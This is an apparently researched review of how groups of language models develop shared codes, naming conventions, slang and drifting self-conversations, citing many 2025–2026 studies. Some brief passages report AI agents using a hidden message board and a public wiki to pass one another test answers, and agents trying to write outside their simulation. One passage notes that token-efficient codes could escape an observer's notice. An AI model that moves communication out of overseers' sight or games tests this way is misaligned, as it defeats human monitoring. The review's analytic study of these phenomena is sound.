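Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the languages were compositional, meaning that a message's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together. They were also "morphologically productive", meaning that known parts can be used to form new words, as when an English speaker adds "-ness" to an adjective they have just learned. For the Veyru, suppose "gr" means a green glow and "lo" means a low hum. An agent that meets both together for the first time could write "grlo" and expect its partner to understand.

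Three things were essential for a new language to develop:

- pressure to communicate efficiently
- strong models
- a "postmortem" between rounds, in which the agents could agree on conventions

The postmortem makes the result easier to understand. Unlike Russell's speechless elders, language models already have a language, so they can discuss what took too long and agree on something shorter. The agents came up with the code, but the researchers provided the meeting and the time pressure.

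Businesses did something very similar when telegraph companies charged by the word. They bought codebooks in which one odd word stood for a whole sentence. Text about such codes is surely in the models' training data, along with military brevity codes and doctors' abbreviations. The idea of a code is therefore old, but it is unlikely that any web page used "@D8fB" for that instruction to an alien's rescuer.

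The form of a code also depends on what the designer penalizes. "@D8fB" has five characters, far fewer than an English sentence. But a common English word is often a single token, while a string like this can take several, so the reduction in tokens is probably smaller than the character count suggests. If the designer penalized each token, a code made of short common words might incur a smaller penalty and be harder for an observer to notice.

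Newcomers could learn a language from seeing it in use, without a lesson or a glossary, and they took an active part in learning it. Only inventing a language required a strong model, and weaker models that could not have developed one could still learn it. This bears on whether agents can build on one another's inventions, which is one of the harder tests for the creation view. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the "potential" for cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it inherits. "Potential" is a reasonable word, because learning a code from its users is only the first step.

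### Which pressures matter

Facebook's bots and the Veyru agents departed from English for different reasons. Both of Facebook's bots were learning, and nothing kept them to English. Their reward did not penalise long messages, and the message quoted in the press was hardly efficient. The Veyru agents had a reason to be brief and a meeting where they could agree on how to shorten their messages. The Facebook problem can be fixed by rewarding ordinary language, and the Veyru one by making brevity less valuable or removing the meeting.

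Giving language models a shared task is often not enough to make them depart from ordinary language. According to Carmeli and colleagues, Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated referential games produced short conventions when the models were optimised for both success and short messages. Chaabouni and colleagues had earlier found something similar in agents trained from scratch, whose codes became efficient only after the researchers penalised length. Without such a penalty, a language model can keep writing English, which its partner already understands.

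Shorthand outside such experiments may have similar causes. Schmidt Sciences points to the OpenAI agents that developed shorthand on a hidden message board in July 2026, but nobody varied the pressures on those agents, so it is difficult to tell which pressures mattered.

### Whether other models understand

Carmeli and colleagues' private codes provide the most direct comparison between model families. Each receiver either had the sender's dictionary, wrote a dictionary of its own before reading the message, or did not know that a code was in use. These are the results for flags:

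| Sender | Receiver | With the sender's dictionary | With its own dictionary | Unaware of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | 60% | 18% | 17% |
| Pixtral | Pixtral | 80% | 62% | 22% |
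| Pixtral | GPT-4o | 63% | 29% | 34% |
| Pixtral | Qwen2-VL | 78% | 32% | 24% |

When each side wrote its own dictionary, copies of one model averaged 64% and different models averaged 32%. When the receiver had the sender's dictionary, the averages were 83% and 77%. Using copies of one model therefore added 32 points when the receiver had to guess the code, but only 6 when it had the dictionary.

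Two copies of a model can agree because they answer the same request in nearly the same way, which is a simpler explanation of the 64% than a private understanding between them. In one example, two instances of Qwen2-VL wrote their dictionaries separately, before exchanging any message. Both chose "zor" for blue, "fep" for yellow, "kiv" for orange and "mak" for green, and the rest of their words for colours and shapes matched too. Interaction played no part in this, so the amplification view easily explains the result.

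The same explanation accounts for the different models. Writing its own dictionary raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Qwen2-VL's messages only from 46% to 48%, and it did slightly worse on Pixtral's. A dictionary is useful only if it resembles the sender's. (Pixtral's scores need some caution, because it did far better with these codes than it had with ordinary English.)

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had only one message to convey their meaning. Agents that work together for many rounds can learn a code over time, as GlossoGen's newcomers did. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that mixed populations developed abilities beyond those of their weakest members. So a difference in strength doesn't prevent a shared language, though a difference in training data or developer is not quite the same thing. Downes notes that agents in the simulated towns used less slang and jargon when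 different models took part. Perhaps a phrase catches on more easily among agents that were already inclined to use it.

People are in much the same position as an unfamiliar model. Carmeli and colleagues showed GPT-4o's descriptions of made-up flags to 15 volunteers who had no dictionary. The volunteers chose the right flag 85% of the time for ordinary English, 43% for the concise language and 31% for the private code. The last figure is about three times chance and close to the four models' average of 33%, while GPT-4o itself scored 53%. A person with Qwen2-VL's dictionary could read "dia fep qua mak qua" in a few seconds. A language like the Veyru agents' is harder to follow because its vocabulary grows over many rounds, so a reader has to keep up with the postmortems as well as the messages.

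## How shared words and habits spread through groups of language models

The agents that developed a code under time pressure could meet between rounds and agree on new terms. Most large groups have no such meeting, and an agent may interact with only one other at a time. These groups can still develop a common vocabulary, through a process that researchers worked out using very simple agents long before language models existed.

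### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group settles on a name without a leader or a vote. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a list of names for the same object. All the lists start empty, and every meeting follows the same steps:

1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer doesn't have that name, it adds it to its list.
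4. If the hearer already has the name, both agents delete all their other names.

An agent never sees anyone else's list. A game with four agents might go like this:

| Meeting | What happens | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 makes up Q and says it to 2 | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | 3 makes up M and says it to 4 | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | 1 says Q to 3 | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
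| 4 | 3 says Q to 4 | Q | Q | M, Q | M, Q |
| 5 | 2 says Q to 4 | Q | Q | M, Q | Q |
| 6 | 4 says Q to 3 | Q | Q | Q | Q |

M has now disappeared permanently, though it was as good a name as Q. In meeting 4, agent 3 could just as easily have said M. Agent 4 already had that name, so both agents would have deleted their other names, leaving the group split two against two again.

### Language models in the same game

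Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the game to groups of language models, usually 24 copies of one model with ten letters as the possible names. Both players in a pair chose a name at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the player's last five encounters and presented them all as rounds against a single "Player 2".

Every group agreed on a name. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of two Llama models did so by round 15, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups also agreed when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters. With 26 letters, they always settled on A, because interaction amplified a preference that individual agents already had. A single agent with no memory nearly always picked A first.

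While designing the prompts, the researchers found that agents often treated the other player as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to inflict one, though nobody had asked them to. The agents probably learned this habit in training, because people mostly write about games as contests.

### A bias that first choices don't reveal

The more surprising result came from games with only two names, Q and M. The first column below gives the share of first choices that went to M when the agents had no memory. The second gives how many of the 40 groups settled on M.

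| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the first-choice figures differs reliably from one half, yet Llama groups almost always chose M. The evidence of a group preference is weaker for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

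To find the source of the bias, the researchers recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to different memories. After a match it kept its name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. These two habits can't explain the bias, because if agents followed them strictly and remembered only one encounter, a Q player and an M player who met would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

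The bias appeared once agents had two encounters in memory. An agent that had matched on Q and then met an M player switched to M 93.6% of the time, while an agent that had matched on M and then met a Q player switched to Q 84.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the agents chose M 56.3% of the time in their third encounter. The bias then reinforces itself, because agents that encounter M more often also match on it more often.

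Post-training doesn't seem to cause the bias. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, using two random strings of letters and digits as the names. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with no memory and 63.0% of the time after one encounter. No text on the internet gives a reason to prefer one random string to another, so this bias looks like an accident of the model's weights.

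### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a name, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
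| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without a committed minority pushing them to, even when every agent remembered only successful rounds with it. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's convention.

The 2% figure for Llama 3 is hard to compare with the others. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters instead of five, so they forgot the old convention sooner, and the researchers ran each of these tests only three times. It is safer to conclude that the percentage depends heavily on the model and on which name the group already uses.

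### What changes in a larger group

Flint and colleagues then asked how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Their table of a model's responses covers the 1,365 memory states possible with two names and a memory of up to five encounters. Simulations based on the table closely matched games played by the models.

For names they used pairs of words that earlier research had linked to social bias. In groups of 24, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both showed three patterns:

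- Amplification: agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at first, and groups chose it even more often.
- Creation: agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- Reversal: agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

The words were only labels that earned points, so a group's choice of "gay" did not reflect an opinion. The choice also varied by model, with Qwen and Phi groups settling on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

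Group size mattered because chance has less effect in a large group. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time gives a majority of heads in only 58% of sets of 25 tosses, but in practically every set of 10,000. In a small group, a few early matches can make either name win, while a large group almost always settles on the name that the agents' responses favour. GPT-4o groups chose "African" 63% of the time at the smallest size shown and every time at the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal on "straight" and "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

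For very large groups one can skip the simulation and solve an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents in memory state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* and *j*.

The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts those that enter it. Every *P* follows from the table of 1,365 responses, so the equation's only group-level input is the rule for pairing agents.

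That favours the amplification view, though in a weaker form than its name suggests, because the group may amplify the opposite of the agent's first preference. The computation is feasible only because the game is tiny. With ten names instead of two, the table would need about ten billion entries, and nobody could fill in such a table for agents that write freely. In practice, running the group may be the only way to find out what it will do.

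Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time, but many real systems show each agent the opinions of all the others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured the majority's influence under those conditions, using three models in groups of 20 to 500. As groups got larger, that influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck on a position that their members would not have chosen. In both naming-game studies, however, every group consisted of copies of one model.

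### Copying on a public wiki

Agents outside the laboratory have left a record that allows a similar analysis. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass one another answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines the names and wording of the 1,201 accounts that wrote on pages about the test. Each agent worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so habits could persist only through the wiki's pages.

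The agents had to choose usernames, and they built them from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. Newcomers copied pieces roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the names they could see. If a fifth of the last thirty names included "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it. "Watcher" was common one day, and "Scout" was common three days later.

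De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this with a model in which a newcomer copies each piece from a recent name 93% of the time and invents one 7% of the time. The model produced 252 different pieces, the most common of which was used 477 times, compared with 256 and 432 on the wiki. They chose the 7% to fit those two numbers, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks. The same setting also reproduced how common all the other pieces were, which is better evidence. The model gave no piece an advantage over another.

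Wording followed a similar rule. The researchers took 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If form A makes up a share ρ of the uses already on a page, the probability that the next agent writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ.

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A out of habit, whatever the page shows, and μ_B is the same chance for B. The two chances added up to 0.28 on average for habits such as capital letters, but only 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki.

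On average, this rule slowly moves a page towards a share of μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), which depends only on the model's own habits. As a page grows from 3 uses to 300, an early departure from that share shrinks to about 28% of its original size if μ_A + μ_B is 0.28, but only to 66% if the sum is 0.09. The agents' training therefore largely decides the outcome for capital letters, while the outcome for a newly coined term depends much more on who wrote first.

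Copying therefore explains both why the agents soon wrote alike and why their pages differed from one another. It also makes such a group easy to steer. An outsider who edits a page with little activity can establish the wording for everyone who arrives later, without having to keep promoting it as a committed minority must.

The logs record what was on a page but not whether an agent read it. Agents on the same page were often working on the same question, so they could have arrived at similar wording without copying. That explanation is less convincing for coined terms such as "R4", because an agent that had never seen the term would have had little reason to write it.

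### Slang in simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company in New York, has studied agents that live together for longer. Its simulated towns have dozens of locations, jobs, a currency and a constitution that the agents can amend by voting. In its first study, reported in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company ran five towns of ten agents with the same roles and rules, and varied only the language model.

The second study, published in September 2026, followed eight groups over days and weeks. One agent, running on a model from the French company Mistral, wrote "the ledger remembers" to warn that the town records what everyone does and that reputations depend on that record. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, agents later used the phrase more than 5,000 times. Baronchelli adds that some expressions became patterns for new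 ones.

The linguist Tony Thorne, who runs a slang archive at King's College London, read the transcripts for the Guardian and found them "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien". That is a fair judgement of the style of a line such as "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry", which Downes attributes to one of Google's agents. (Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with gold.) Thorne (2026), in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, then asked ChatGPT for its opinion of the findings, but its answer can't tell us much about how the towns' agents used their words.

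A count of 5,000 is good evidence that a phrase spread, but not that it was useful. On the wiki, copying alone made a few name pieces far more popular than the rest. Nobody has reported testing whether agents behaved differently after reading "the ledger remembers" than after reading a plain warning.

Some headlines went much further, such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Nothing in the findings shows that the agents meant to baffle people, though they may well have done so. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said more modestly that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them.

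Each town was run only once, so it is also hard to tell why towns with several different models produced less slang. The difference could be due to a single agent in one of the other towns that happened to coin a catchy phrase early.

In a much larger study, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* traced new names through more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few caught on. Those that did tended to be names that agents had seen often, and in the towns and on the social network, shorter names caught on more often. Agents close to the one that had coined a name were the most likely to adopt it.

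The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which suggests that the names met a need. After the agents in one town tried to write to the world outside their simulation, many new names soon appeared. Shared words may therefore be a sign that a group has taken up a project, even one that nobody assigned.

In follow-up experiments, Baronchelli and colleagues gave agents objects with no distinguishing features. The agents labelled them anyway, and separate groups settled on different labels. This is some of the better evidence for the creation view, because neither the objects nor the agents' training determined which label a group would adopt. But each group created only a convention, and any model could have learned the habit of naming things from human writing.

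### Three agents and a store that decays

Most of these groups could rely on lasting records, but Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents only temporary ones. The agents had a shared text store and a way to send messages, but no memory from one turn to the next. Letters and digits in the store gradually became garbled, and after about 16 cycles the system deleted the text. To preserve any text, the agents had to read, rewrite and save it again.

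The instructions were "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" In each cycle, the models also received the cycle number and a request to continue. Five groups combined Claude, Kimi and Gemini models, which come from three developers, and five combined two Kimis with a Gemini. Each group ran for 100 cycles.

All ten groups produced long, connected bodies of writing, the longest nearly a million characters. They also found different ways to cope with the decay. Some kept adding to a few large entries, others wrote a fresh summary every cycle, and two groups created hundreds of descriptive titles, such as "garden_fragment_6_the_breathing_body", and used the list of titles itself as a memory. (Titles didn't decay until the system deleted the entry.)

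Jones and Hauert looked for lasting vocabulary by searching for terms that agents used at least ten times over 20 or more cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Some names lasted for almost the whole run, long after the text that introduced them was gone. Jones and Hauert see this as culture as the anthropologist Dan Sperber describes it, in which ideas survive because people keep rebuilding them from imperfect copies.

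The search was rough, and the most common terms it found include ordinary words such as "Unlike" and "Latin". Others, such as "Lyra", "Kael" and "Void Garden", sound like stock fantasy. Models from different developers can evidently sustain a shared vocabulary, but if they can all rebuild it easily, they may all have had it already.

Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they never varied the rate of decay, so they can't say whether it caused these results. They also didn't give the same store to one agent working alone. When they asked single models to write a text of similar length in one go, the models refused or got stuck in loops, but those models had no store to return to. An agent with no memory that reads its own old notes is in much the same position as one that reads a partner's, so a single agent might also have kept returning to Lyra and Kael for 100 cycles.

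## What two models talk about when they are given no task

Jones and Hauert's three agents had a decaying store to look after, but two chatbots that only exchange messages have no store or reward. If the experimenter gives them no task, whatever they discuss has to come from their training, the opening instruction and each other's replies.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The 2025 conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually went through three phases:

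1. The copies greeted each other and began to discuss consciousness and what it is like to be an AI.
2. They thanked and praised each other at length.
3. They turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words and rows of emoji, and sometimes sent messages that were almost empty.

Anthropic called the last phase a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a state that conversations settle into from many starting points. It counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. In one conversation, the models wrote the spiral emoji 2,725 times.

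People often misquote how common the bliss was. Anthropic reported that 90% to 100% of conversations quickly turned to consciousness or related questions, and that "most" had moved on to cosmic unity by turn 30. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post about the finding, gives a figure of about 100% for the bliss itself, and Ko and Geiping give one above 90%. The difference matters because two AIs with nothing else to discuss might well bring up AI minds, but it is harder to see why they would move on to Sanskrit.

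Claude also reached the same state in automated safety tests where it had a specific task or role, in about 13% of conversations within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began with plans for a criminal network, including cryptocurrency laundering and "dead drop locations", and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Anthropic's Kyle Fish for the podcast 80,000 Hours, reports that some of the conversations began as adversarial.

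When Anthropic let the models end the conversation whenever they liked, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. That phase may therefore have arisen partly because the models had to keep replying after they had finished talking. This supports the artefact view, though it doesn't explain why Claude turned to mysticism rather than, say, jokes.

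Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts and asked for its interpretation. Claude described the conversations as joyful and thought they should continue. This is weak evidence that Claude had been steering towards such conversations, because a model trained to be warm and curious would probably praise many other friendly conversations.

### Later versions of Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic published a larger comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on tests of the new model. For each model in the comparison, Anthropic ran 200 conversations between two copies. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and began with a variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the shares that Anthropic singled out.

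| Model | Most common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

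The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

The change of topic is smaller than it looks. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, but the "uncertainty" that replaced it was mostly the model's uncertainty about its own experience. One conversation opened with "What's your experience like right now?" and a request for an unrehearsed answer. Slightly different categories would have put many of these conversations under consciousness.

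Changes in categories also make it hard to compare these results with those from 2025. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary that includes values from Anthropic's charts, lists consciousness as the main topic in about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations. A year earlier, the same model had discussed it in at least 90%. In 2025 Anthropic counted conversations that explored the subject at all, while in 2026 it gave each conversation one main topic. It had also changed the opening instruction.

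The endings of Mythos Preview's conversations support the idea that the copies were stuck. In one conversation, they wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised "No more echoes from me" and the other accepted the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji. The set-up required 30 turns, so neither copy could stop replying.

None of these conversations produced a project. Some pairs invented a small task or question at the start, but Anthropic found that this structure faded within a few turns, after which the models either tried to leave or repeated themselves. That is roughly the opposite of what the creation view would predict if conversation alone could supply new goals. (The models had no tools, no lasting memory and nothing to gain, so it is a weak test of what agents with those things would do.)

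Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on self-conversations. It does report that the concern Mythos 5.1 raised most often in interviews was whether its reports about itself were valid. This is close to Mythos Preview's favourite topic, but Mythos 5.1 raised it without a second copy to talk to. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found "few surprises" in the welfare assessment of the 5.2 models, which were released in November. Anthropic had reported self-conversations in that part of earlier cards.

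### Other developers' models

Not all chatbots end up in spiritual bliss. In informal tests in early 2026, copies of various models talked to each other for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems, writing rules and revising them. Two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into capital letters and invented physics, with phrases such as "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS".

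GPT-5.2's habit was hard to remove. When the opening message told the copies to talk about climbing, they still got stuck in a loop. When an instruction forbade systems, mathematics and code, they complied for a while, but by turn 22 one copy had written a branching decision procedure. When given both the climbing topic and the ban, they stayed on climbing, but the conversation became a technical analysis of how one failure on the wall causes the next.

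The wording of the openings can't be the whole explanation for Claude's mysticism, because GPT-5.2 got the same openings and built software. But phrases like "Explore freely" and "Go wherever feels right" do sound a bit meditative, and they may have strengthened a tendency Claude already had. A plainly worded opening would be a useful control.

### Debates between different models

When two copies of a model share a habit, we can't tell which is influencing the other. Ko and Geiping provide the most direct evidence on pairs of separately trained models, although their models were given a subject to discuss. In their 20-turn debates on 20 topics, one model argued in favour and the other against. They compared seven main models, including small ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

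The researchers used a standard program to turn each message into 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for the topic, which leaves mostly differences in how a model talks. They used the numbers for the last message as the debate's endpoint.

When models debated their own copies, the conversations started out alike and then separated by model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in comparable places. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping calculated

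S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A).

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of B, the nearest other model. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

That threshold is too low. If D is the distance between the two centres, then d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², so

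S(A) = 1 + [W(B) + D²] / W(A).

The score can't fall below 1, and two models with exactly the same habits would each score about 2. Four of the eight models in the comparison scored less than 2. A low score can mean that two models overlap, but it can also mean that the neighbour's endpoints are tightly bunched. Gemini 2.5 Flash does look distinctive. For the other models, the repeated runs and the differences in conversational style are better evidence of distinctiveness than the score.

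Those differences were large. Another language model rated every message from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement and flattery. Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12.

For mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the endpoints that models A and B reach with their own copies, and let *m* be A's endpoint when it debates B. The pull on A is

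α = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|².

α is 0 if model A ends where it usually does and 1 if it ends where model B usually does. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, with an α of 0.67, followed by Nemotron at 0.59 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.54. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and moved every partner more than that partner moved it.

| Pair | How much closer their endpoints were | Model that pulled harder (difference in α) |
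|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68% | GPT-4o mini (0.36) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | GPT-4o mini (0.25) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku | 37% | Claude Haiku (0.48) |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32% | Claude Haiku (0.51) |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4% | Claude Haiku (0.54) |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.33) |

The middle column shows how the distance between two models' endpoints differed when they debated each other rather than their own copies. The average reduction across 17 pairs was 24%. The two models that came closest were both made by OpenAI, which may be why, but GPT-4o mini also came quite close to a Google model.

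Both measures probably exaggerate the influence. Two messages from one debate respond to each other, so they should be more alike than messages from separate debates. And a model that ignored its partner would still tend to get an α above zero, because its endpoint varies from run to run. If the run that set *s*_A was unusual, the next one will probably end nearer the model's average, which tends to lie on the partner's side. The same variation accounts for some of the movement in other directions, which was about 0.7 to 0.9 times the distance between the two models' usual endpoints. A better baseline would be a second set of debates between copies, measured in the same way.

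This problem affects the ratings of style less. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves, and models that debated GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became more flattering. So a habit can pass between separately trained models within 20 turns. But in each case one partner already had the habit, which fits the amplification view better than the creation view.

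Mixed pairs with no task sometimes produce odder results. In the informal tests of 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour called "synchroil", the colour of AIs recognising each other, and wrote a five-clause covenant in its honour. Several turns later, Claude remarked that they were probably in a loop. Grok carried on, and the conversation eventually dwindled to silence. Mixed pairs were also less repetitive by a rough measure. A compression program shrank their text about three- or fourfold, compared with at least ninefold for nearly all pairs of copies. Longer files compress better, so length could explain part of that gap.

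The colour was new, and might not have come up if either model had talked to a copy of itself. But both models tend to do something close to inventing a word and then treating it as sacred anyway.

### How a faint tendency can take over

The simplest explanation for all this drift is the recursive one that Scott Alexander proposed for Claude, in which each reply slightly strengthens a bias in the message before it. Suppose a model's message has odds of 1 to 99 of turning to a spiritual theme, which is a probability of 1%, and the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every turn. After 30 turns they are

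1.2³⁰ / 99 ≈ 237 / 99 ≈ 2.4 to 1.

The theme has gone from very unlikely to more than twice as likely as not. The result depends heavily on the growth factor:

| Growth in the odds per turn | After 7 turns | After 20 turns | After 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| 1.2 | 3.5% | 27.9% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.0% | 65.7% | 96.4% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured Claude's growth factor and it may not stay constant. But they make two findings less puzzling. The theme would still be rare at seven turns, when copies of Opus 4 chose to stop. And a modest change in training could lower the factor enough to make an ending disappear in the next generation of models.

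Researchers can study recursion without a conversation. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models. Each model saw only the previous model's text and had to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

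To find an attractor, they compared the value at the start of many chains with the value at the end and fitted a straight line. Suppose the line for positivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

end = 0.54 + 0.1 × start.

A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.54, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.64. Only a text that starts at 0.6 ends where it began, so 0.6 is the attractor. The slope of 0.1 means that a tenth of the starting difference between two texts remains at the end, so the attractor is strong. With a slope of 1, there would be no attractor.

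Perez and colleagues found such attractors, which were stronger when the instructions were more open-ended and stronger for toxicity than for length. The models in these chains had no partner to please and no reason to discuss themselves, so repeated small changes are enough to make different texts converge. The result about instructions also fits the taskless conversations, whose instructions are about as open-ended as possible.

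Ko and Geiping cite a related result from Zhilin Wang and colleagues, who had language models paraphrase a text repeatedly. The text ended up alternating between two versions, rather like the copies that exchange goodbyes.

### What would separate the explanations

Recursion explains how a tendency grows, but not why that tendency grows rather than another. There are three other possible explanations for that, and all four could be partly right.

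| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive bias | The theme grows turn by turn, even if a model only reads its own text | Replace the partner with the model's own earlier messages |
| Agreeableness | The theme stops growing if the partner disagrees | Script a partner that politely objects |
| Training for character | Endings change when post-training changes | Compare versions from different stages of training |
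| Self-reference | The theme disappears if the models don't think about being AIs | Hide that the partner is an AI, or set another subject |

Self-reference explains the first phase of Claude's conversations well, because consciousness often came up in the opening message, before any bias could have built up over many turns. It explains the other results less well. GPT-5.2 could also have talked about being an AI, but it designed systems instead, and Opus 4 sometimes reached the spiritual phase from tasks that had nothing to do with AI minds. The role a model plays also matters. When one copy of Grok 4.1 Fast played a human user, the pair discussed fantasy football, video games and beer recipes, while a Claude model playing the user kept finding ways to leave, such as closing the browser tab.

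Agreeableness probably helps to explain the second phase, in which each round of thanks prompted another. But a model can get stuck without being agreeable. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative model in Ko and Geiping's debates, and its Fast version escalated as much as any other model when it had no task. Claude also turned to mysticism when its partner was an auditor trying to get it to misbehave.

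Besides the differences between Claude generations, there is some other evidence that training affects what the models talk about. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at intermediate stages of training, and the informal tests of 2026 included several of these versions. At one stage of training on example answers, every conversation between copies ended with the same two passages repeated word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. Later in that training, four of five conversations ended in Zen-like calm. With only five conversations per stage, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it does mean that conversations can end in spiritual calm without Anthropic's method of character training.

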